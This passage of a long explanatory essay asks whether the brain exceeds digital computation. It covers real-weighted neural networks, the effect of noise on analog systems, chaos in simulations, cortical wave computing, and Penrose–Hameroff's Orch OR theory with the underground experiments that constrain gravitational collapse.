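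The answers are stored in a weight. In a simplified version, we number all programs and let w be the binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. To look up program 5,000, the network keeps doubling w and dropping the whole-number part until the 5,000th digit comes first. (In the actual construction, the weight encodes an infinite series of logic circuits, one for each input length, and the network finds the right circuit and runs it.) The network reads the answer from the weight instead of working it out, so an engineer setting the weight would already need to have solved the halting problem.

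Perhaps nature could set the weight. Siegelmann and Sontag compare the weights to the stiffness of a spring, which affects how the spring moves even though nobody can measure it exactly. Almost all real numbers are non-computable, meaning that no program prints their digits, so a randomly chosen stiffness would almost certainly be non-computable too. But the digits of a randomly chosen number are like a record of coin tosses, and De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956) that giving a computer fair coin tosses does not let it compute any new functions. The weight would have to contain the right digits, and nobody has suggested how a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, would get them.

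The network's extra power would also depend on weights with a great many digits. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that in a computation of T steps, only the first digits of each weight affect the result, and the number of those digits is proportional to T. Over any fixed period, a network with suitable rational weights would therefore give the same answers. The extra power appears only if the computation can run for as long as it needs to, with the weights accurate to more and more digits. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, are accurate to roughly 18 decimal digits, or 60 binary ones. A network that read one binary digit per second from a weight of that precision would run out of digits after a minute.

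### What noise does to analog computers

Siegelmann and Sontag conceded that their work might be irrelevant to human thought, since neurons are usually considered imprecise. They also suggested that the imprecision might limit only what an outside observer can read from the system, while the system itself uses every digit. But physical noise disturbs the system itself, with drastic effects.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied analog systems whose internal values stay within fixed bounds and receive a small random disturbance at every step. They required only that the output be right with a probability somewhat better than one half. Under mild assumptions about the noise, they proved that any amount of it, however small, reduces such a system to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states and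 no tape. A finite automaton can tell whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. It cannot tell whether a string contains as many 0s as 1s, because the running difference can grow without limit. Noise has this effect because it blurs nearby states together, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many distinguishable states.

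Some kinds of noise leave even less computing power. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, so it is usually small but has some chance of being large. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network (one with feedback loops) subject to such noise cannot even determine reliably whether a string of arbitrary length began with a 0. At each step, the noise has at least a small probability, c, of putting the network into a state unrelated to its previous one. The influence of the first symbol therefore shrinks at least as fast as (1 − c)^r over r further steps. If c is 1 per cent, less than one part in 20,000 of that influence is left after 1,000 steps.

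The theorems remove only the advantage that infinitely precise weights were supposed to give brains over laptops. A laptop also has finite memory and noisy transistors, so strictly speaking it too is a finite automaton, and it would eventually lose the information about how its input began. Digital circuits postpone this by restoring each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which makes errors extremely rare. A brain can still compute a great deal, because it can have an enormous number of distinguishable states and its owner can write things down.

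Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated the precision of real synapses in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. In a three-dimensional reconstruction of a tiny piece of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, they looked for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving cell. Both synapses had received the same signals, so they should have grown to the same size. Their sizes typically differed by about 8 per cent, while synapses in the whole sample varied about 60-fold. That precision and range allow about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits of information per synapse. In 2024, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues used a different statistical method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* and found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

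A synapse has other properties besides its size, and its true precision may be better than this because measurement errors add to the differences. But a synapse would need to be precise to thousands of digits for Siegelmann and Sontag's construction to do anything interesting with it.

### Undecidability in physics

Neural networks with real weights are an invention, but the known laws of physics also contain some examples of non-computable behaviour. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the ordinary wave equation, which describes sound among other things, can turn a computable starting wave into a non-computable one. In three dimensions, waves can converge on a point, and the height of the wave there depends on the slope of the starting wave as well as its height. Their starting wave has infinitely many ripples. The ripples are so small that a computer can calculate the wave's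 height to any accuracy, but they affect its slope in a way that no computer can calculate.

So the example needs detail at every scale, which real air lacks because it is made of molecules. Weihrauch and Zhong (2002), in *Is wave propagation computable or can wave computers beat the Turing machine?*, proved that the later wave is computable if the starting wave and its slope are both computable. A post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, *non-computable waves*, reports that Ning Zhong also proved that the evolution of a single quantum particle is computable from its starting state and the force acting on it.

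Another example concerns a material's *spectral gap*, the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, which strongly affects how the material behaves when cold. In *Undecidability of the spectral gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) described a family of imaginary materials, each a flat grid of quantum particles. The forces between neighbouring particles encode a Turing machine, and the material has a gap or not depending on whether that machine halts. No general method can therefore decide which of these materials have gaps. But this holds only for infinitely large grids, and brains are finite. A computer could in principle calculate the energies of any finite grid from a finite table of numbers.

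In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much bigger conclusion from results of this kind. They argue that a final theory of physics stated as an algorithm would be a formal system, so by Gödel's theorem and related results, some facts about the universe would be impossible to derive from it. They infer that, since those facts hold anyway, the universe must contain something non-algorithmic and therefore cannot be a computer simulation. If this were right, we could hardly assume that a computer can simulate a brain.

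However, a simulation does not have to prove theorems about itself. John Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of squares, each alive or dead, and the next state of each square depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A few lines of code can compute every step, but no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever die out. That question is undecidable because patterns in the game can imitate Turing machines. A universe could also be full of undecidable questions and still be possible to simulate one moment at a time. To show that our universe cannot be simulated this way, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues would need an example of a single step that cannot be computed, and Gödel's theorem does not supply one.

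Ord's *Hypercomputation* surveys ten designs for machines more powerful than Turing's and groups their requirements under headings such as infinite memory, infinite computation and non-computable sources of information. Ord considers the failure to build one so far poor evidence that it is impossible, and compares the subject to non-Euclidean geometry, which looked like a mathematical game until Einstein used it to describe gravity. That is a good reason not to declare hypercomputers impossible, but it gives no support to the idea that the brain, which is warm and noisy and has synapses in only a couple of dozen sizes, is a hypercomputer.

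### Why computers get chaos wrong

The argument from chaos needs no hypercomputers. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and keep only the fractional part. Then do the same to the result, and so on. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and keeping the fractional part removes the digit that has crossed the point. Starting from 0.1011 (which is 11/16), the sequence is 0.011, 0.11, 0.1 and then 0. A number with 53 binary digits after the point reaches zero within 53 steps and stays there. (The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 significant digits.)

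The true map, by contrast, wanders forever from almost every starting point, spending equal time in parts of the interval of equal length. It also has cycles that repeat forever, such as 1/3, 2/3, 1/3. But the binary digits of 1/3 never end, so a computer that cuts them off leaves the cycle and ends at zero, as it does from every other starting point.

Specialists had long known about this case. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied multipliers other than 2. A computer using the 32-bit format has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so they could find out where each one ends up. From this they calculated the averages a computer would produce if it ran for ever from infinitely many starting points, and compared them with the exact answers.

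Every even multiplier leads to zero, while odd whole numbers give averages that are nearly right. Fractions are more worrying because the output looks reasonable but is wrong. Some averages are off by up to 7.5 per cent with a multiplier of 3/2, and by up to 14 per cent with 4/3. A computer has finitely many numbers available, so the sequence must eventually return to an earlier value and then repeat. With a multiplier of 3/2 there are only ten possible cycles, the longest 11,050 steps, whereas the true map has cycles of unlimited length.

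Boghosian and colleagues argued that more digits would not solve the problem, and that models of turbulence and of molecules probably have it too. Boghosian told Tufts Now (2019) that the problem affects "all current and future digital computers". Coveney has since traced it to Sharkovskii's theorem about cycles, according to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025).

The science writer Roger Highfield, who has written books with Coveney, applied this work to AI in September 2026. *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (Highfield, 2026) argues against the view that a mind depends only on the computation being carried out, whatever carries it out. Highfield points out that brains are full of feedback and chaos. If consciousness depends on the exact dynamics of a living, analog brain, a digital copy of those dynamics may drift until it is something else, and adding digits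 won't prevent this. So one shouldn't assume that a computer can reproduce everything a brain does.

This argument is mainly about consciousness, and it depends on a theory of consciousness that may not be true. But one could easily adapt it to intelligence by supposing that people think as well as they do because of chaotic dynamics that computers get wrong.

### Does a mind need one exact trajectory?

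Suppose an engineer builds the doubling map as an analog circuit, in which a voltage represents the number, and sets the starting voltage to an accuracy of one part in a million, or about 20 binary digits. After 20 doublings, the original setting has no detectable influence on the voltage, and what the circuit does next depends on electrical noise. The circuit loses its starting digits sooner than the computer does, but it doesn't get stuck at zero, because the lost digits are replaced by noise rather than by zeros.

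A programmer can copy that as well. If the program puts a random digit at the end of the number after each doubling, then after 53 steps all 2^53 possible values are equally likely, which is the right distribution to within the last digit. The collapse to zero is a peculiarity of doubling in binary. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) explains that doubling involves no rounding after the start, so no new digits replace the ones it removes. Most chaotic systems do involve rounding. Even the doubling map avoids the collapse in a number format based on logarithms, because the rounding errors there happen to supply new digits.

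A digital computer can follow the exact trajectory for any chosen number of steps if it starts with enough digits. Each doubling uses up one binary digit. *On the numerical simulation of propagation of micro-level inherent uncertainty* (2011) gives the example of starting at π/4, where 25 decimal digits are enough for 40 reliable steps. The claim that more precision doesn't help is therefore about runs of unlimited length with a fixed number of digits. More digits do help when the run has a fixed length, and a brain runs for only a limited time.

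A person's abilities could not depend on the brain following one exact trajectory. The same 2011 paper argues that the starting conditions of some physical systems are inherently uncertain at a microscopic level, and that chaos amplifies this uncertainty until it is visible. If the brain is chaotic, one displaced molecule would soon change its detailed state. Such disturbances happen all the time and people keep their abilities, so those abilities must depend on something that many slightly different trajectories have in common.

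Boghosian and colleagues have an answer to this, because they argue that computers get the common features wrong. They are also right that the shadowing lemma, a theorem often used to defend simulations, does not help. By the lemma, a computed trajectory stays close to some true one under certain conditions, but that true trajectory may be very untypical. For example, the computed sequences of the doubling map that end at zero are all true trajectories, but untypical ones. So it matters how large the errors are in systems more like a brain.

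Later evidence on this is fairly reassuring. Klöwer and colleagues found that 64-bit numbers make the long-run distribution much more accurate for the same family of maps, and that the cycles are usually too long to matter. In the Lorenz 1996 system, a simple model of the atmosphere, they found that cycle length grows exponentially with the number of variables. By extrapolation, a climate model with a million variables would not repeat itself in any run that present-day computers could complete. A detailed model of a brain would have far more variables. But a simulation that doesn't repeat itself can still be wrong, and they say it remains unclear how far even high-precision simulations differ from the true continuous system.

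Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, give more reason for caution. They tested four chaotic maps with between 1 and 24 binary digits and found that averages often improve at first as a run gets longer, then get worse. For one standard map with 24 digits, the average over 95 steps was about 200 times more accurate than the average over an endless run. Adding a digit can also increase the final error, as it did for this map between 23 and 24 digits. Random rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down by chance, greatly improved the results for some maps and made others worse at low precision. They advise taking many short runs instead of one long one. They also note that low-precision weather forecasts have worked well, and suggest this may be because large systems have a huge number of possible states.

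So errors are a real problem for anyone running a faithful simulation of a brain for a very long time, though nobody knows how serious they would be. To establish a limit on machine intelligence, one would have to show that the errors destroy the simulated brain's abilities and that no other kind of program could have those abilities. Today's AI systems, which don't simulate brains, work with very few digits of precision. Ah-Weng and Coveney complain that AI is driving chip designers away from precise arithmetic. Between two recent generations of Nvidia's AI hardware, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic fell by about 97 per cent, while that of 4-bit arithmetic rose by half. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, fewer than the number of synapse sizes Bartol and colleagues found.

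### Brain waves as an analog computer

Highfield also cites a theory of how the brain might use continuous quantities. Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy, neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in 2026. They propose that thought depends on waves of electrical activity that travel across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that these waves compute by interfering with each other.

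When two waves meet, their heights add. Suppose both have a height of 1 and the same frequency. If they are in step, the combined wave has a height of 2. If one is a quarter of a cycle behind, the combined height is about 1.4, and if it is half a cycle behind, they cancel. The brain could therefore represent any value in a continuous range by shifting one wave against the other, and do so in many places at once.

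In the theory, slower waves (called alpha and beta) carry goals and rules, while faster gamma waves carry information from the senses. The slow waves act like moving stencils, determining which patches of cortex can process information at a given moment. According to the Picower Institute, the part of MIT where the three work, they think the brain needs something like this because many neurons take part in several networks, and changing the connections between neurons is too slow to explain how quickly people switch from one thought to another.

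Their evidence comes from decades of recordings. In tasks that involve holding something in mind, gamma activity rises when beta activity falls, as one would expect if beta waves suppressed it. Waves travel across the cortex in straight lines or circles, and Miller's laboratory has linked their movements to particular functions. There is also evidence that the electric fields of large groups of neurons affect when individual neurons fire, so the waves may be more than a by-product. Three anaesthetics that act on different molecules all disrupt the waves in similar ways as they cause unconsciousness. The Picower Institute adds that anaesthetics push waves out of phase with each other, which would interfere with any computation that depended on phase.

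This evidence makes it plausible that waves help to organise activity in the brain, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the sums of interfering waves as the results of calculations, which is what "analog" means in the theory. The evidence from anaesthesia is more about consciousness than computation, and anaesthetics change many things besides waves. Miller accepts that there is no direct evidence yet. "This is a theory," he told the Picower Institute, and his laboratory plans to look for signs of analog computation in recordings of brain waves.

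Even if the theory is right, it does not follow that brains can compute more than digital computers can. Adding two waves is easy for a digital computer. The gamma waves in question have frequencies of up to about 60 cycles per second, and by a standard theorem of signal processing, a signal with no higher frequencies can be reconstructed from slightly more than 120 measurements a second. Because the signal is noisy, each measurement needs only a limited number of digits. A full simulation would have to do this for a great many places at once and also model how the waves and the neurons affect each other. That might take a great deal of computation, but a digital computer could still do it in principle.

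Analog computing has a real advantage in efficiency. A typical digital circuit uses a few hundred transistors to add two 16-digit binary numbers, while an analog circuit can add two currents by joining two wires. But noise limits the accuracy of analog results. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error only by the square root of their number, so each further binary digit of accuracy takes four times as many measurements, and ten further digits take about a million times as many. A digital adder can handle ten more digits with ten more copies of the same small circuit. Analog methods therefore tend to be more efficient when a rough answer will do, and digital methods when accuracy matters.

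Miller, Brincat and Roy argue that evolution favours brains that get more computation out of each unit of energy, so it would be surprising if it had not made use of a method that the brain's physics provides. Engineers can use the same method. They were already building analog chips for neural networks when Siegelmann and Sontag wrote their paper in 1994, and if interfering waves prove to be an especially energy-efficient way to think, nothing in the theory limits them to living tissue.

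## How would Penrose's theory of quantum collapse make thought non-computable?

If mathematicians can do something that no Turing machine can, as Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem, then some process in their brains must be non-computable. He found no suitable process in the known laws of physics, so he looked for a place where those laws are incomplete. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, call the incompleteness of quantum theory "the only serious possibility". In the 1990s, Penrose had combined his ideas with those of Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist who had already suggested that protein tubes inside neurons process information. Their theory, *orchestrated objective reduction* (Orch OR), makes three claims, any of which could be true without the others: gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse, a non-computable rule determines the outcome, and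 neurons have evolved to use this process.

### Superposition and collapse

A quantum particle can be in a *superposition* of two places, meaning that its state combines "here" and "there", each with a numerical weight. The two parts can interfere with each other like waves and produce patterns that neither would produce alone. This interference distinguishes a superposition from a particle that is in one unknown place. The Schrödinger equation determines how the state changes over time, smoothly and without randomness.

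But anyone who measures the particle's position finds it in one place. The weights give only the probability of each result, and after the measurement the state contains only the place where the particle turned up. Physicists call this sudden, random change the *collapse* or *reduction* of the state.

The Schrödinger equation contains no such jump. A detector is made of the same kinds of particles as the thing it measures, so according to the equation it should end up in a superposition of having clicked and not having clicked. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated this with a cat whose life depends on the decay of one atom, so that the cat should end up both alive and dead. This is the *measurement problem*, and physicists still disagree about the solution. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg treated the quantum state as a tool for calculating probabilities. In Hugh Everett's theory, both results happen,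 in separate worlds.

Penrose thinks that collapse is a real physical event, which he calls *objective reduction*, that the Schrödinger equation leaves out and that happens whether or not anyone is looking. In Orch OR, consciousness results from collapse, whereas some early quantum theorists suggested that a conscious observer causes collapse.

### Why gravity might end a superposition

In Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time. A heavy object in one place curves them slightly differently from the same object in another place, so an object in a superposition of two places should produce a superposition of two spacetimes. To say how a quantum state changes, physicists need a single notion of time passing, and two differently curved spacetimes don't supply one. Energy in quantum theory is closely tied to change over time, so Penrose concludes that the energy of such a superposition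 is slightly uncertain. An unstable atomic nucleus also has an uncertain energy, and the greater the uncertainty, the sooner it tends to decay. Penrose (2026), in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, applies the same reasoning to superpositions. They should last on average about

t = ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 10^-34 joule-seconds.

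To find E, imagine two copies of the object in exactly the same position. Pull one away until the distance between them equals the separation in the superposition, and count only the work done against their gravitational attraction. That work is E. More generally, if δρ is the difference between the two mass densities at each point and G is the gravitational constant, then

E = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

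The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had derived essentially the same lifetime in a different way in the 1980s, so physicists call the theory the Diósi–Penrose model.

Because gravity is weak, E is tiny for small objects. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a cat would collapse in less than 10^-43 seconds. Between these extremes, a crystal cube a hundredth of a millimetre across, displaced by the width of an atomic nucleus, should stay in superposition for seconds or perhaps minutes.

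The formula also needs a small distance, R₀, over which to spread each particle's mass. If particles were exact points, E would be infinite and every superposition would collapse at once, which clearly does not happen. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse. Diósi treated R₀ as an unknown constant of nature for experiments to determine. Penrose proposed using the distance over which the nucleus's position is spread out in the material. His version is easier to test because it leaves no number to adjust.

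### How many tubulins does a thought need?

The protein tubes in Orch OR are *microtubules*, which are 25 nanometres wide and help to give cells their shape. They are made of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. In the theory, each tubulin can be in a superposition of two electrical states, and the positions of its atomic nuclei differ between the two by about the width of a nucleus. Signals from other neurons influence how the superposition develops, which is what "orchestrated" refers to in the theory's name. The collapse leaves each tubulin in a definite state, and the pattern of these states affects whether the neuron fires, and so what the person does. Hameroff and Penrose also identify the collapse with a moment of conscious experience.

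They first linked the collapses to brain waves with a frequency of about 40 cycles per second, which allows 25 milliseconds for each collapse. The number of tubulins follows from the formula:

1. A lifetime of 25 milliseconds requires E to be ħ divided by 0.025 seconds, or about 4 × 10^-33 joules.
2. Moving one carbon nucleus by its own width contributes about Gm²/a, where m is its mass and a its radius, which Hameroff and Penrose take to be 2.5 × 10^-15 metres. This comes to about 10^-47 joules.
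3. The superposition therefore has to include about 4 × 10^14 nuclei.
4. A tubulin has over ten thousand atoms, so this means tens of billions of tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give the figure as roughly 2 × 10^10.

If one tubulin in a thousand took part, 20,000 neurons would be enough. That is a plausible size for a group of neurons working together, and Hameroff and Penrose count it in the theory's favour.

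But 25 milliseconds is a very long time for a large superposition to survive in warm tissue. They have therefore suggested that collapses happen much faster and that the slow brain waves are *beats*. Two vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles per second drift in and out of step 40 times a second, as two slightly mistuned strings make a note that throbs. The superposition then needs to last only about 10^-7 seconds. A shorter lifetime, however, requires a larger E and so more tubulins. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, give the number as 10^15, about one ten-thousandth of all the tubulins in the brain. For 10^-8 seconds, Hameroff and Penrose suggest around 10^18, or one per cent of the brain. The last column below scales up the 25-millisecond figure in proportion to E.

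| Lifetime | E required (joules) | Tubulins, as published | Tubulins, scaled from 25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2 × 10^-34 | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10^-33 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 10^-7 seconds | 10^-27 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 10^-8 seconds | 10^-26 | 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 |

The published figures don't quite fit together, and Hameroff and Penrose call their own estimates "extremely rough".

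One objection is that E is too small to affect a protein. For a superposition that lasts 25 milliseconds, E is about a trillion times smaller than the thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reasonably reply that E is an uncertainty in energy, not something that pushes on the protein, and that it only sets how long the superposition lasts.

The size of R₀ is a more serious difficulty. The calculation above treats each nucleus as a compact ball, but Penrose's rule is to use the spread in the nucleus's position as R₀. In a cold germanium crystal this is about 5 × 10^-12 metres, some 2,000 times the radius in step 2, and in a warm protein it should be larger still. If a nucleus is spread that widely, moving it by the width of the compact ball hardly changes where the mass is. For a shift of such a small distance d, E is roughly Gm²d²/(20R₀³). With the germanium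 value for R₀, each nucleus contributes tens of billions of times less than in step 2, and a 25-millisecond collapse would need more tubulins than the whole brain contains. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge "a large uncertainty" about how spread out the nuclei are. Unless the nuclei move much further than they suppose, their figures seem to depend on a much sharper mass distribution than Penrose's rule allows.

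### The missing rule

Nothing described so far is non-computable. Until it collapses, the superposition follows the Schrödinger equation, and Hameroff and Penrose describe this stage as deterministic and algorithmic. In the current form of the theory, the collapse happens at a random time, like the decay of a radioactive atom. In standard quantum theory the outcome is also random, and random choices do not let a computer compute any new functions.

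Non-computability is an additional assumption about the outcome of collapse. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that "some non-computational new physics" might determine which states the collapse picks out. In *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), Sergi, Messina and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, describe the supposed law as deterministic but non-computable, and as "yet-to-be-formulated". Penrose's 2026 paper doesn't formulate it either.

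A deterministic but non-computable rule for collapse is easy to invent. Suppose we number all computer programs, and the nth collapse in some isolated system goes left if program n eventually halts and right if it runs for ever. No program could predict every outcome, and anyone who could watch the collapses would have a hypercomputer. The example also shows how much Penrose is assuming. A non-computable law of collapse would have to break one of the assumptions of Gandy's theorem, perhaps the one about finitely many states, since the shape of spacetime can vary continuously.

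Physicists have recorded enormous numbers of quantum measurements, and the results look random. Hameroff and Penrose say this is because, in almost every experiment, the particle becomes linked with a lot of surrounding matter, which contributes most of E and collapses first. The disorder of that matter makes the outcome effectively random, so any non-computable influence is "completely masked". The influence would show only in a system that was both highly organised and well isolated, as they think microtubules are.

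This explanation is consistent, but it means that ordinary experiments cannot provide evidence for or against the rule. Even results from a perfectly isolated system would not show whether the rule is computable, because for any finite list of results there is a program that prints it. A non-computable sequence can also look random. The binary digits of Ω, a number defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, pass every computable test for randomness and yet encode the answers to the halting problem. Support for a non-computable rule would therefore have to come from a well-supported physical theory that implied one. At present it comes from the argument about Gödel's theorem, which most logicians reject.

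The rule would also have to be useful. A mathematician who wonders whether an equation has a solution gains nothing from a non-computable process unconnected to that equation. The microtubules would have to be arranged so that the collapse depended on the right answer. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that natural selection favoured brains that could use collapse for understanding, but without knowing the rule, nobody can work out whether such an arrangement is possible.

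### The search for radiation from collapse

The claim about gravity is easier to test. A direct test would put a fairly heavy object into a superposition and check whether it collapses within the predicted time. Penrose and others proposed doing this with a mirror weighing about 10^-12 kilograms, which should collapse within 2 to 13 thousandths of a second. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, explain that experiments are still far from this. Physicists have put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but the atoms are far too light. They have also put vibrations of about 10^16 carbon atoms in diamond into a superposition, but that superposition lasted only about 10^-12 seconds.

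Donadi and colleagues used an indirect method instead. The lifetime formula gives the average time to collapse but doesn't describe what happens during the collapse. Diósi had supplied a full equation of motion, in which collapse gives every particle tiny random kicks. A charged particle gives off radiation when it is kicked, so all ordinary matter should faintly glow with X-rays and gamma rays. At suitable energies the protons in a nucleus radiate together, so a germanium nucleus, which has 32 protons, radiates 32², or 1,024, times as much as a single proton. Because the kicks never stop, experimenters can look for this radiation without creating a superposition.

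The experiment took place under a mountain at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. Donadi and colleagues used a germanium crystal 8 centimetres across, inside a shield of copper and lead, and collected data for about 62 days. They counted 576 events in the chosen energy range. Their simulation of known sources, mainly traces of radioactivity in the equipment, predicted 506.

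The expected number of extra events from collapse is about 1.8 × 10^-29 cubic metres divided by R₀³. Penrose's value of R₀ for germanium, about 5 × 10^-12 metres, gives roughly 140,000 events, so his version fails by a wide margin. Donadi and colleagues calculated, with 95 per cent probability, that R₀ is more than 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

Two larger detectors, both built for other purposes, have since raised the limit set at Gran Sasso. *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* (Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues, 2022) used an array of germanium detectors designed to look for a rare kind of radioactive decay. The total exposure was equivalent to watching 37.5 kilograms of germanium for a year. The best estimate of the signal was 6 events, with an uncertainty of about 400. After a published correction, the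 limit is about 8.7 × 10^-11 metres.

The strongest limit comes from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso that contains several tonnes of liquid xenon. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) searched 1.16 tonne-years of data at lower energies. At these energies the radiation's wavelength is about the size of an atom, so radiation from the negative electrons partly cancels radiation from the positive protons, and their calculation allowed for this. They found no significant excess and put R₀ above 4.5 × 10^-10 metres at 95 per cent confidence.

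R₀ also has an upper limit, because if it were too large, collapse would be too slow to explain why people never see objects in two places at once. Aprile and colleagues cite a limit of about 10^-7 metres for objects a hundredth of a millimetre across. Some values of R₀ therefore remain possible in Diósi's equation, but any of them would make E in a microtubule far smaller than even Penrose's value does.

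### What the experiments ruled out

Donadi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that Penrose's proposal, "in the present formulation, is ruled out". Three of them, including Diósi, have since stated the result more narrowly. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (October 2026), Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues explained that the experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's equation of motion and Penrose's choice of R₀. The lifetime formula alone predicts no radiation, so in their view the experiment did not test it.

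Diósi's equation also assumes that the kicks contain all frequencies equally. If the high frequencies were weaker, matter would give off less of the radiation these detectors can measure. Curceanu and colleagues accept that such a theory could survive, but they insist that its supporters must give definite numbers and test them against other experiments, such as measurements of heating and very small forces.

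Orch OR still has a problem under this narrower reading. Donadi and colleagues derived Diósi's equation from the lifetime formula and one further assumption, that collapse happens at random times like radioactive decay. Hameroff and Penrose described collapse this way in 2014. A defender of the theory who wants to keep the lifetime formula and Penrose's choice of R₀ now needs a different account of how collapse happens.

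In his 2026 paper, Penrose accepts that the Gran Sasso result appears to rule out models in which collapse heats matter, and he proposes one in which it does not. He starts from a puzzle about relativity. Suppose an object in a superposition of left and right collapses to the left. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. For some of them, the right-hand alternative has already disappeared while the left-hand one might still disappear, which would leave no object at all. Penrose avoids this by supposing that the object was really on the left from the moment the superposition began, although both alternatives persist in what he calls "quantum reality" until the collapse. The object never jumps, so it gives off no heat or radiation.

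This would explain why the detectors found nothing, but they would also have found nothing if gravity doesn't cause collapse. Penrose presents the idea with diagrams and has no equation of motion for it, so the obvious test is still to put a heavy enough object into a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts. If it collapsed in the predicted time, that would be a major discovery in physics and would make objective reduction credible. It would not show that the outcomes are non-computable, because Diósi's equation gives the same lifetime with random outcomes.

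### Could a machine use it?

If Penrose is right about all of it, including the non-computable rule, a digital computer could not reproduce what collapse does in a brain, however fast it was. Neither could an ordinary quantum computer, because it follows the Schrödinger equation until someone measures it, and the measuring equipment would introduce the masking randomness that Hameroff and Penrose describe.

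But Hameroff and Penrose call each collapse "a purely physical process". It needs enough mass in superposition, organised in the right way and isolated for long enough. They think microtubules meet these conditions, but the lifetime formula doesn't require tubulin or a living cell. The same law would apply to the small mirrors and crystals that physicists hope to put into superposition. If neurons can use that law, engineers could in principle build a device that does too and connect it to a digital computer, much as some computers already contain chips that generate random numbers from electrical noise.

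Building a device that uses this kind of collapse might be extremely difficult. Nobody knows the rule that governs the collapse or how to arrange matter to make use of it, whereas evolution has had over a billion years to work with microtubules. A long delay could matter a great deal in practice. But the limit in Penrose's theory applies to machines that only compute, and a machine with such a device would do more than compute.

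## Do brains rely on quantum effects?

Penrose's theory requires large superpositions to survive inside neurons. So does the more modest idea that the brain is an ordinary quantum computer, which needs no new physics. Such a brain would compute only what a Turing machine can, but a classical computer might need an impossible amount of time or memory to copy it. Both ideas depend on whether a quantum state can last long enough in warm, wet tissue to affect what a person thinks.

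### Quantum chemistry and quantum thought

Every brain relies on quantum effects in one sense, because all chemistry does. Classical physics can't explain why atoms bond or why molecules have their shapes. But the same is true of plants and computer chips. In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) therefore apply a stricter test to each supposed case, asking whether a purely classical account of the mechanism would get something observable wrong.

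Some enzymes pass this test. They speed up reactions in which a hydrogen nucleus moves, and the nucleus sometimes *tunnels*, which means it gets through an energy barrier without enough energy to climb over it. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy, tunnels less easily, so substituting it slows the reaction. In some enzymes, the size of the slowdown and how it varies with temperature don't match what would happen if the nucleus only climbed over the barrier.

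Birds may also use a quantum effect to sense the Earth's magnetic field. In a leading theory, light produces pairs of molecules with one unpaired electron each. The field affects how the spins of the two electrons (their intrinsic magnetism) change together, which alters what the molecules turn into. Researchers are still unsure which molecules do this in a living bird, or how the chemical change reaches the nerves.

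These effects may be useful to organisms, but they are brief and involve only a few particles. A simulation of a neuron could account for tunnelling just by using the right reaction rates. A quantum theory of thinking, by contrast, requires a superposition spanning many molecules to last long enough to influence which neurons fire.

### How long could a superposition last in the brain?

Suppose a speck of dust in water is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the speck bounces off differently in the two cases, so its path now contains information about where the speck is. The two alternatives can then no longer interfere, and the speck behaves as if it were in one unknown place. This loss of quantum superposition through contact with the surroundings is called *decoherence*. It happens much faster than friction does, because one molecule can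 carry away the information while hardly disturbing the speck.

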